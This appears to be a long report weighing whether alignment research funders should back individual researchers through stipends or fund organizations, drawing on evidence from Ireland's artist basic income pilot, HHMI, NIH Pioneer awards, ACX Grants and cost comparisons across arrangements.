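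An experienced theorist could do very well at Resolution, which pays well above nonprofit and academic norms and will give its research directors substantial freedom within their areas. But it doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, and it acknowledges that this could reduce their opportunities. It has asked for ideas about how the field could create something like postdoctoral positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. It will also fund some outside research through a small regranting budget.

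### Independence with an office

The MATS Residency, announced in August 2026, comes closer to the LTFF's long research stipends. It will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year, for 6 to 24 months each, to pursue their own agendas. One track is for people changing fields, one is for founders, and one offers a two-year staff position as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in an office in Berkeley, London or Washington. At the end, they get four to eight weeks of help with their next move.

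If the MATS Residency fills all 30 places each year and residents stay for a year on average, it will support about 30 people at a time. In 2022, about 50 people lived on LTFF stipends, though many of them were still learning. The Residency also covers policy research, so it will support fewer than 30 technical researchers.

Applicants need a research plan, a work sample and two references, but not a PhD or published papers. For the two-year position, MATS wants the references to come from people who have directly supervised or evaluated the applicant's work. Someone who has spent three years alone on a mathematical theory may struggle to find two such people. MATS planned to interview its first shortlist in early December 2026 and make final offers later that month.

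## What has funding unaffiliated people shown in other fields?

The strongest evidence on paying individuals for creative work comes from Ireland, where the government gave 2,000 randomly selected artists €325 a week for more than three years. They spent more time on their art than a control group and finished more work. Two American programmes that gave leading biomedical scientists long, flexible grants also had good results, but those scientists already had laboratories and unusually strong records. The evidence is weakest for the programmes most like alignment stipends, and consists mostly of accounts of what recipients did next.

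### Ireland's payments to artists

Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts pilot ran from August 2022 to February 2026. Applicants didn't have to propose a project or show that their work was good. They needed two pieces of evidence that they were active in the arts, such as earnings, membership of a professional body or work in a curated exhibition. Even a pair of rejected grant applications could count. *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)* (Feldkircher and O'Donnell, 2024) reports that 8,206 applicants were eligible. The government randomly selected 2,000 to receive the money and about 1,000 as a control group, who got €650 a year for completing two surveys.

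The two groups may have differed despite the random draw, because 408 people declined a place in the control group while 27 declined the money. Feldkircher and O'Donnell therefore compared how much each group had changed since the start, a method called difference-in-differences. After a year, the time recipients spent making work had risen from 21.3 to 23.9 hours a week, while the control group's had fallen from 21.6 to 20.4. The estimated effect was 3.8 hours a week, the sum of the recipients' 2.6-hour rise and the control group's 1.2-hour fall.

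Most of the effects were larger after two years, according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025), a summary of the later results.

| Difference from the control group | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Creative practice, hours a week | almost 8 more | 11 more |
| Making work, hours a week (part of the above) | 3.8 more | 5.3 more |
| Chance of finishing new work in the past six months | 7.7 points higher | 14 points higher |
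| Works finished in the past six months | 3.6 more | 3.9 more |

About half of the 5.3-hour difference came from the control group cutting back. The share of that group who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5% over the two years, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. So the payment seems to have done as much to keep people working as to increase their hours.

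Artists reported all these figures themselves. They knew which group they were in, and both groups had a reason to make the payment look effective, since they might benefit if it continued. The surveys also didn't measure quality. Feldkircher and O'Donnell warned that a drop in the number of new works could be a good sign if artists were spending longer on better ones.

A programme for artists in New York State had similar results. Its researchers report in Miami Living Magazine that recipients spent about 3.9 more hours a week on arts work and 2.4 fewer on other work than comparable applicants who weren't selected. This fits the "work-preference" model that *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work-Preference Labor Supply Model* (2026) examines. In this model, artists value the work itself and take other jobs mainly to pay for it, so they use extra money to make time for art rather than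 leisure.

### How far the Irish results apply to research

Many alignment researchers, like these artists, probably want to do the work even when it pays badly. If so, a stipend should give them more time for research. But the Irish payment was only €16,900 a year before tax, roughly a quarter of the average LTFF stipend in 2022–23. It topped up other income, whereas a stipend usually replaces a salary, so a funder can't use the Irish figures to estimate how many hours of research a full stipend would add.

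The financial benefits carry over less well to alignment research. Sanders and Piggott (2026) report in *What happens when you give artists free money?* that recipients earned about €500 a month more from art than the control group, while their income from other work fell by about €280 and their benefits by €100. Unlike artists, someone working on a theory of agency usually can't sell what they make in the extra time.

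Ireland also recovered some of its spending through tax receipts and welfare savings. The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* puts the cost at €105 million before these are counted and under €72 million after. It reports benefits of €1.39 for every €1 spent, mostly from recipients' improved wellbeing. A charity funding alignment research recovers nothing through tax, and it values useful research more than improvements in researchers' wellbeing.

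Wellbeing may still affect the research. After two years, 54% of recipients had recently felt depressed or downhearted, compared with 75% of the control group. Guaranteed income might also let researchers work on problems that take longer to solve, but the Irish surveys didn't test this.

*Basic Income for the Arts*, from Ireland's Department of Culture, Communications and Sport, reports that a secure income had no effect on how likely artists were to apply for arts funding. But one recipient found it liberating to work without having to fit ideas into applications to the Arts Council, the country's main arts funder. People may apply just as often but feel freer about what they propose.

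Sanders and Piggott also point out that a permanent scheme could encourage more people to become artists, which would change who receives the money and perhaps how well the scheme works. Oliver Habryka had a similar worry about generous alignment stipends. The pilot can't settle this, because its participants were already active in the arts or had recently trained for them.

The permanent scheme has started badly. It will pay 2,000 artists for three years, then choose a different 2,000. Baker (2026), in *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*, reports that more than 10,000 people applied but that the government had selected only 1,247 by early December 2026. It was holding back the other places until it had dealt with all 166 appeals from people it had ruled ineligible. Some rejected applicants called the process "maddening" and said it lacked transparency, according to The Irish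 Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026). Officials who use a lottery don't have to rank artists, but they still have to decide who is eligible as an artist. An alignment fund that chose by lottery would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because it would have to decide who was ready to do research.

### Scientists with long, forgiving grants

The best-known study of funding people rather than projects examines the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American funder of biomedical research. HHMI appoints scientists for several years at a time and lets them choose their own problems. Its first review is fairly lenient about results. More than 80% of investigators win renewal, and the rest receive two years of reduced support. The median investigator stays for 16 years. By contrast, a standard grant from the National Institutes of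 Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, pays for a specific project and ends if the agency doesn't renew it.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them mainly with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. MIT News describes a second comparison group of 92 scientists with a longer and more selective kind of NIH grant. The study followed everyone's publications until 2006.

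Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled HHMI investigators in their past papers, funding and career stage, then compared changes in the two groups' output. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. It also led to 35% more "flops", which are papers cited less than any the scientist had published before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age.

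They took the increase in both hits and flops as a sign that HHMI's scientists were taking more risks. The hits are better evidence of this than the flops, which on these figures rose only about as fast as the total number of papers.

The 96% is also less certain than it looks. A critique on Nintil, a science and technology blog, points out that another method in the same paper gives 43% and is less vulnerable to differences in the groups' earlier trends. For a scientist who would have written ten top papers without HHMI, the two estimates imply about 20 and 14 papers with it, and either would be a large gain.

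But the HHMI scientists may already have been better before HHMI appointed them. Before their appointments, they had on average 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. By the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many, so most of the gap existed before the appointments. Weighting can correct only for differences the researchers could measure, and those explained just 16% of the variation in whom HHMI chose. HHMI also interviewed candidates and may have recognized people who were about to do their best work. Nintil concludes that the data are compatible with a 96% effect but can't show how much of it came from the funding.

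These scientists were all affiliated with universities, which had nominated them, and they already ran laboratories with students and equipment. HHMI gave people who had proved themselves inside institutions more freedom to take risks while staying there. Independent alignment researchers usually have that freedom but not the laboratory or the 16 years.

### What rejected scientists did

The NIH's Pioneer Award offers five years of flexible funding, about $700,000 a year, to scientists with unusually ambitious ideas. Its evaluators compared 35 early winners with several other groups, including finalists who had narrowly missed the award, and asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers. In Nintil's summary of the results, Pioneers and HHMI investigators ranked roughly level at the top, followed by the finalists and then similar scientists on ordinary NIH grants.

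The finalists are a better comparison group than HHMI's prizewinners, although their records were slightly weaker than the Pioneers'. The evaluators also considered cost and found that the same money spent on randomly chosen NIH grants would have paid for about twice as many papers, usually with more citations in total. The Pioneers' advantage was in their most cited work. Whether the award was worth the money therefore depends on how much more a few outstanding papers matter than many ordinary ones, which is also the main question about hits-based giving.

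According to an earlier evaluation of the award, about 80% of rejected applicants had pursued their proposals at least in part, and 24% had pursued them completely, using other grants or working without funding. So even an award designed for research nobody else would support often changed how fully or how soon the research happened, rather than whether it happened.

Those applicants had salaries and laboratories to fall back on. A rejected alignment researcher with three months' rent in the bank is probably less likely to continue, which would make the grant matter more. But some people do conceptual research in the evenings and might continue without a grant.

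The award also shows how much a flexible grant can change a researcher's plans. Seven of the 21 Pioneers who answered had switched projects, and six of the 21 thought their original project had failed. Nintil considers some failures healthy in a programme meant to support risky work.

### Fellowships that don't require a post

Several programmes pay people directly, whether or not they have an employer. The MacArthur Foundation chooses fellows from confidential nominations and takes no applications. In recent years it has paid each fellow $800,000 over five years, with no required project or report. Guggenheim fellowships go to applicants with a substantial record in scholarship or the arts. They usually last six months to a year, and the amount varies.

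The other two programmes funded people earlier in their careers. The Thiel Fellowship began in 2011, offering $100,000 over two years to people under 20 who would skip or leave university. Emergent Ventures, which the economist Tyler Cowen started in 2018 at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, makes grants of varying sizes based on a short application. Cowen makes most of the decisions, so he acts much like a regrantor with a large budget.

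None of the four seems to have published a comparison between the people it chose and similar people it turned down. Their famous recipients might have succeeded anyway. For example, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described it in a paper in 2013, the year before winning a Thiel Fellowship. The money may still have helped Buterin work on Ethereum full-time.

Choosing people by personal judgement is also an old practice. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for more than 20 years, told his staff to distrust written references because referees exaggerate, assuming that rival candidates' backers will too. He advised getting to know many shrewd scientists well enough that they would speak frankly, and funding only candidates about whom there was no doubt. Alignment funders have followed his advice about seeking frank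 opinions more than his advice about doubt. Their funding bar moves with the budget, so they regularly support people the managers have doubts about.

### Following up ACX Grants

ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander runs through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, is the closest of these precedents to the LTFF. It makes one-off grants to individuals and small teams in many fields, including AI safety. Its first two rounds, in 2021 and 2024, cost about $3 million in total. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a third round funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6%. Alexander turned down some good ideas because nobody could assess them thoroughly enough.

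Alexander also publishes follow-ups on the grants. For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*, grantees rated their own progress after a year on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. Two and a half years later, in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, Alexander reviewed each project again, quoting the grantees and adding comments. The LTFF published many explanations of why it had made grants, but nothing as systematic about what happened afterwards.

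Some outcomes in the reviews are hard even to classify. One grant supported a campaign for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, apparently hoping that neither would pass, and the rival narrowly won. Alexander couldn't decide whether the grant had succeeded. Another grant supported a team that built software to check the designs of drug trials and showed it to American and European regulators. When GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety, and two of its members later worked on interpretability at Anthropic. Alexander approved of the change but wondered what the original project might have achieved.

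A survey on medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers led to a published paper, as planned. Alexander liked the paper but found it hard to tell whether it would change anyone's mind or make such trials more likely. Many alignment grants also produce a paper or forum post whose effect nobody can measure.

One neuroscientist found that a project would take more work than the grant could support, and returned the money. Alexander publicly praised this honesty, which probably makes it easier for the next grantee to return money too.

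These reviews rely on grantees' replies. Of the first 24 projects on the three-year list, six had sent no new update, though some of the requests had gone to spam folders. Alexander had also lost track of a project to replicate psychology studies, which had been running for years and had tested 11 papers. A missing update therefore isn't a reliable sign of failure, as Nuño Sempere also found with the LTFF's early grants. The reviews also lack a comparison group.

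### Where alignment stipends differ

The precedents differ from alignment stipends, and from one another, in four ways that affect how much a funder can learn from them.

| | Record at entry | Length of support | Colleagues | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish artists | Some work or training in the arts | Over 3 years | Not provided | Hours are countable, quality isn't |
| HHMI investigators | Major papers | Median 16 years | Laboratory and university | Citations, after several years |
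| NIH Pioneers | Strong research record | 5 years | Laboratory and university | Citations and expert ratings |
| MacArthur and Guggenheim fellows | Substantial achievements | 5 years; 6–12 months | Their existing ones | Hard, since fields vary |
| Thiel fellows | Early promise | 2 years | Other fellows | Easiest for companies |
| Emergent Ventures and ACX grantees | Varies widely | Usually one grant | Varies | Depends on the project |
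| Alignment stipends | Often short | Usually 6 months | Often few | Hard, especially for theory |

Most alignment stipends have given short-term support to people with short track records and few colleagues, for work whose results are hard to judge. No programme in the table with good evidence had all four features. The HHMI study is weak evidence for funding a newcomer to work alone for six months. It is better evidence for the LTFF's longer grants to established researchers such as Alexander Turner and Vanessa Kosoy, though even these were short by HHMI's standards.

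It is less clear how to treat newcomers. In a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), discussed on Nintil, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. This resembles the LTFF's practice of giving many people six months of funding. But the model assumes a fixed set of projects, and Nintil's objection is that scientists choose what to propose partly by how long they expect to have. If funders stop projects early, few people will propose slow ones, the same problem that short stipends create for theorists.

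Ireland's evaluation method may be easier to copy than its payments. The control group cost about €650,000 a year, or 2% of what the recipients received, and 97% of its members were still participating after a year. An alignment funder could pay 170 rejected applicants $750 each for a yearly survey. The total would be $127,500, less than two average stipends. Finding enough people near a single fund's cutoff would be harder, so several funders might have to pool their applicants.

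## Should funders back people or organizations?

A donor with an extra $1 million for alignment research could spend it on stipends or give it to an organization that hires researchers. Stipends would buy about ten years of work, by Linchuan Zhang's 2024 estimate for the LTFF. The same money buys less time at an organization, but how much less depends on the kind of research.

### What $1 million buys

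Public figures allow only a rough comparison. *Apollo Research*, a page of extracts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a guess that Apollo spends about $15 million a year. Apollo has around forty people, including managers and support staff, so each would cost about $375,000. Conceptual research should be cheaper because it needs little computing. MIRI budgeted about half its 2019 spending for research staff, so at a similar organization a researcher who earns $100,000 costs about $200,000.

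For someone who runs experiments alone, a year of computing at MATS's maximum of $16,000 a month would raise Zhang's $100,000 to $292,000.

| Arrangement | Cost per person-year | Years of work for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average LTFF stipend, 2022–23 | $74,000 | 13.5 |
| Zhang's estimate | $100,000 | 10 |
| Organization that spends half its budget on researchers | $200,000 | 5 |
| Zhang's estimate plus MATS's maximum for computing | $292,000 | 3.4 |
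| Apollo, all staff | $375,000 | 2.7 |

On these figures, an Apollo employee needs to achieve only about 30% more than someone running experiments alone to be a better use of a funder's money. In conceptual research, an organization has to double what each researcher would achieve alone. Both thresholds are rough, since one depends on a blogger's guess and the other on a seven-year-old budget.

Location can matter as much as employment. One organizer in Eastern Europe estimated that $150,000 a year would hire three leading professors there full-time. At that rate, $1 million would fund 20 years of one professor's work.

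These are averages, but a donor needs to know what an additional $1 million would do. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the safety nonprofit's funding commitments for 2025. Another $1 million would have added about 3% to that total, but it would have nearly doubled the LTFF's public grants for the year. FAR.AI presumably funds its best projects first, so the extra money would probably have gone to less valuable ones, which a large funder might have covered anyway. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes encouraging its grantees to spend more on computing and salaries. A smaller donor to the same organizations may only be replacing money that Coefficient Giving would have given.

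Some large organizations could still use more money, though. Even with $160 million, Resolution expects to need more funding later for additional computing or staff.

### Cheap tests and unusual ideas

Short stipends are a cheap way to test newcomers. Gooen (2023), who runs a two-person research group called QURI, similarly thinks it is legitimate to back many small teams to find a few worth growing. But *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* argues that funders would have to announce that plan, encourage the good teams to grow and quickly stop funding the others, and Gooen doubts that funders do this.

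If someone on a stipend produces little in six months, the funder may not know whether the idea was bad, the person was unsuited to research, or they worked badly alone. An organization can find out by moving the researcher from the failed project to a better one. People who want to move between small organizations often have to resign and apply again, which Gooen says can take two to six months or more.

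But an organization can only test people it is willing to hire. Stipends are more useful for someone whose idea fits no employer's plans, and there may be many such ideas. *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, argues that surprisingly little research directly tackles the alignment of superintelligent systems, though it acknowledges that what counts as such research is debatable. An organization may also be right to have no interest in an idea, so a funder still needs someone who can tell a neglected idea from a poor one.

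### Do alignment researchers add up?

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack". A team stacks if making it four times larger gets the job done in about a quarter of the time. Soares observed that each new person with a strong vision tends to pursue a new direction. In his view, John Wentworth's arrival did little to speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, and Vanessa Kosoy's work didn't overlap with any of theirs. He had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

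If Soares is right, putting five such people in one building gains little, so a funder loses little by paying them separately. But he also guessed that support staff and like-minded collaborators could make one visionary about twice as fast, which favours a small team over a person working alone. If one full-time collaborator doubles the speed, the funder gets the result in half the time for the same total cost.

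Soares was explaining why alignment might take decades, not advising funders. In his simplest model, every vision takes 30 years to succeed, so adding more visions doesn't bring success sooner. One reply changed only one assumption, letting the time each vision takes vary randomly around an average of 30 years. If the times follow an exponential distribution and there are *n* independent visions, the first succeeds after 30/*n* years on average. With five visions, that is six years, the same time five researchers would take if they could divide the work on one 30-year vision perfectly.

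Reality may lie between the two models. Suppose every approach needs at least ten years of work, followed by a random wait that averages 20 years. With five approaches, the first success would take 10 + 20/5, or 14 years, on average, and no number of researchers could bring that below ten. Spreading money across individuals helps in this case too, if their approaches differ and some of them can work.

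A more troubling reply to Soares is that the field's habits may cause the problem. Academics have to build on earlier work to get published, whereas alignment forums tend to reward people for inventing their own theories. Paying researchers to work alone removes another reason to build on others' work. Resolution is betting that theorists who work in the same building will develop each other's ideas. Soares's failed attempts are evidence against that, but they are one person's experience.

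Experimental researchers seem to build on each other's work more easily than conceptual researchers do. Joseph Bloom's code library, Neuronpedia's website and DeepMind's collection of autoencoders each made the others more useful. Soares's argument therefore supports funding individuals mainly in conceptual research, where stipends are also cheapest.

### Independence from AI companies

The Long-Term Future Fund's case for outside critics is a good reason not to leave safety research to AI companies, but nonprofit employees work outside those companies too. To prefer individuals for this reason, a funder has to believe that nonprofits are also too cautious.

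Some organizations may be reluctant to criticize AI companies. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and a public dispute could put that work at risk. An individual with no such arrangement has less to lose and no board to consult. But they also know less about what happens inside the companies and have no lawyers or press staff if a company objects. The manager of another small organization, replying to Gooen, thought that splitting into so many small groups had reduced the movement's influence over policy.

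Funding for both people and organizations increasingly comes from AI. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and notes that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

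Manifund presents regranting as a way to seed independent organizations instead of concentrating talent in AI companies and large charities. But Manifund (2026) also reports that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and it is asking such people to supply part of their own regranting budgets. A researcher could therefore depend for income on someone employed by a company they study. An organization with five funders can risk offending one of them more easily than a person with a single stipend can. Protecting independent criticism therefore depends at least as much on having varied donors as on paying individuals.

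### What an organization adds

Gooen's case for larger organizations comes partly from personal experience. Gooen was a decent programmer working alone but improved much more after joining a sizeable engineering team. At QURI, Gooen felt good about the work but very isolated, and would hesitate to recommend such a position to a junior employee. Setting up a small group also took months of choosing accountants and arranging payments. A larger organization can share specialists in law, personnel, computing and security among many researchers.

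Stable employment also affects who applies. The manager who replied to Gooen found that describing the organization's "bizarre series of runways and grants" put off talented candidates from established institutions. Small employers struggled to offer parental leave or a career path. An organization can also keep a project going when one person leaves, whereas a solo project usually ends when its researcher leaves.

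Organizations can also stop bad projects faster, according to Gooen. A manager can end a project and reassign its staff. A small group that loses its funding is often told to try other donors, then spends months applying to them while its staff lose confidence. The same can happen to a grantee when a funder politely declines to renew a grant.

Joel Tan, who works at a small charity research group, objected that founders work far harder because the organization feels like their own. Gooen replied that it depends on the alternative. Gooen would be less motivated and productive in a mediocre organization, but would welcome a good one that allowed some flexibility. Gooen had liked much about working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but left largely because the university was a poor fit for programming projects.

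Gooen's comparison with business is less convincing. From 2005 to 2023, Apple's value grew from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion, while all the companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator reached a combined $600 billion. But Apple is one of the most successful companies in history, and Gooen picked it after it had succeeded. A fair test would compare the start-ups with every large company an investor might have chosen in 2005.

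How much an organization helps also depends on the research. Shared engineering and secure computers matter a great deal for experiments on advanced models, though coding agents now do some of the engineering. A theorist may need only a salary and two people who understand the work.

### Grantmakers' time

Large grants also take less of an evaluator's time per dollar. Hazell estimated, with low confidence and after only 20 minutes' work, that 30 to 60 people assess AI safety grants full-time. Including leaders, advisers and people in similar roles raises the figure to between 70 and 90. Hazell expected AI safety grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion in 2026.

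Suppose 45 people direct $1 billion. If each works 1,800 hours a year and, like Hazell, spends a third of that on other duties, they have 54,000 hours for grants, or one hour for about every $18,500. At that rate, the LTFF's median six-month stipend of $29,000 would get about an hour and a half of their time, including time spent on rejected applicants.

The time needed to evaluate individual grants is a strong reason for a busy grantmaker to prefer organizations, but it doesn't make stipends impractical for the field. Supporting 100 people on six-month grants of $40,000 would take 200 grants and $8 million a year. If funders accepted one application in five and spent three hours on each application, they would need 3,000 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time grantmakers. That is about 6% of the available time for 0.8% of the money. Year-long grants would halve the hours because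 there would be half as many applications to review.

Even with more evaluators, however, funders might not find enough good applicants. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the team back. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Open Philanthropy usually made much larger grants than the LTFF, so this search may be weak evidence about individuals.

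Manifund proposes using more part-time evaluators. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors starting budgets of $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few opportunities that others have missed. That seems plausible for small stipends, though recent regrantors have given much of their money to organizations.

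### More money than the field can use

In 2026 many funders began to worry that they had too few places to send money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes the expected new wealth as enough to support 100 organizations the size of GiveWell, a large charity evaluator. Ransohoff's lowest estimate is an extra $37 billion of giving a year. One percent of that would pay $100,000 stipends to 3,700 people, close to the highest estimate of how many people now work on AI safety.

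Organizations can absorb money on that scale and stipends can't, because organizations can spend several times as much on each researcher. Coefficient Giving has already moved toward funding organizations. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and its *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

Less new money may arrive than expected. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Mulago Foundation would not count on Ransohoff's figures, given how billionaires' past promises have turned out. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen also suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, so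 a crash could hit old and new donors together. A funder can let 50 stipends expire more easily than an organization can dismiss 50 employees, though the grantees would be no better off than the employees.

Existing nonprofits may also be able to use more money than pessimists expect. MacKenzie Scott has given nonprofits more than $26 billion since 2019 in large, unrestricted gifts (Fortune, 2026). But Scott could choose among charities in many fields, and far fewer work on alignment.

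If the money does arrive, the low cost of stipends will matter less. A funder with plenty of money and few evaluators would care more about whether someone working alone can do something an organization can't.

### Is there room to stay alone?

EA Funds' response to the coming funding is to use small first grants to create organizations. By that standard, someone who spends ten years alone on a theory is a poor investment, however good the theory, because their work doesn't increase how much money the field can spend. Kosoy's and Wentworth's early stipends would have been hard to justify this way.

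The Transformative AI Fund leaves some room for independent researchers. EA Funds expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for, so it takes applications from anyone. That reasoning applies well to a lone researcher with a strange idea. But setting aside 10% of the fund's initial $1 million for such people would pay only one of them for a year.

Funders should be wary of backing only people who already plan to hire, because some future founders will look like independent researchers when they apply, as Robert Long did. Manifund reports that Timaeus began as a six-month research project.

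The emphasis on founders could also push researchers into starting organizations they don't want to run. A good theorist might spend a year on payroll and hiring. Gooen, who also favours organizations, thinks the field already creates too many tiny ones. Gooen would rather see larger organizations set up divisions where new teams can try out ideas, and let a team become independent later if it has good reason to.

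### Between a stipend and a job

The research organization Rethink Priorities became QURI's fiscal sponsor, which Gooen called a solid win. But sponsorship provided only some of the benefits of a larger organization, and Rethink Priorities could take on few new projects. If a sponsor charges 10%, $1 million still pays for nine years of work at $100,000 a year.

A host organization can give a researcher colleagues. Gooen points to Convergent Research, which runs "focused research organizations" as largely independent projects that share legal and operational support. A similar arrangement could suit a theorist with one or two collaborators, the team size Soares tentatively favours.

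People can also try working together before anyone offers them a salary. AI Safety Camp connects researchers with newcomers to work on research directions that are often neglected. It sought up to $126,000 for the basic costs of its twelfth edition, including organizers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. This is a cheap way to test both people and ideas, but participants would need another source of income.

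Gooen would like QURI's staff to be able to leave for a few months at a time and come back. Independent researchers could do the reverse, spending two months a year at an organization to get criticism and learn new methods, then returning to their own agenda. The organization would have to pay for supervision and protect its confidential work, so a funder might need to cover those costs.

A host's problems also affect the researchers it hosts. Gooen had heard that FTX's collapse caused problems for every project housed at Effective Ventures, including ones with no other connection to FTX. A funder could reduce this risk by letting researchers take the rest of their grant to another host.
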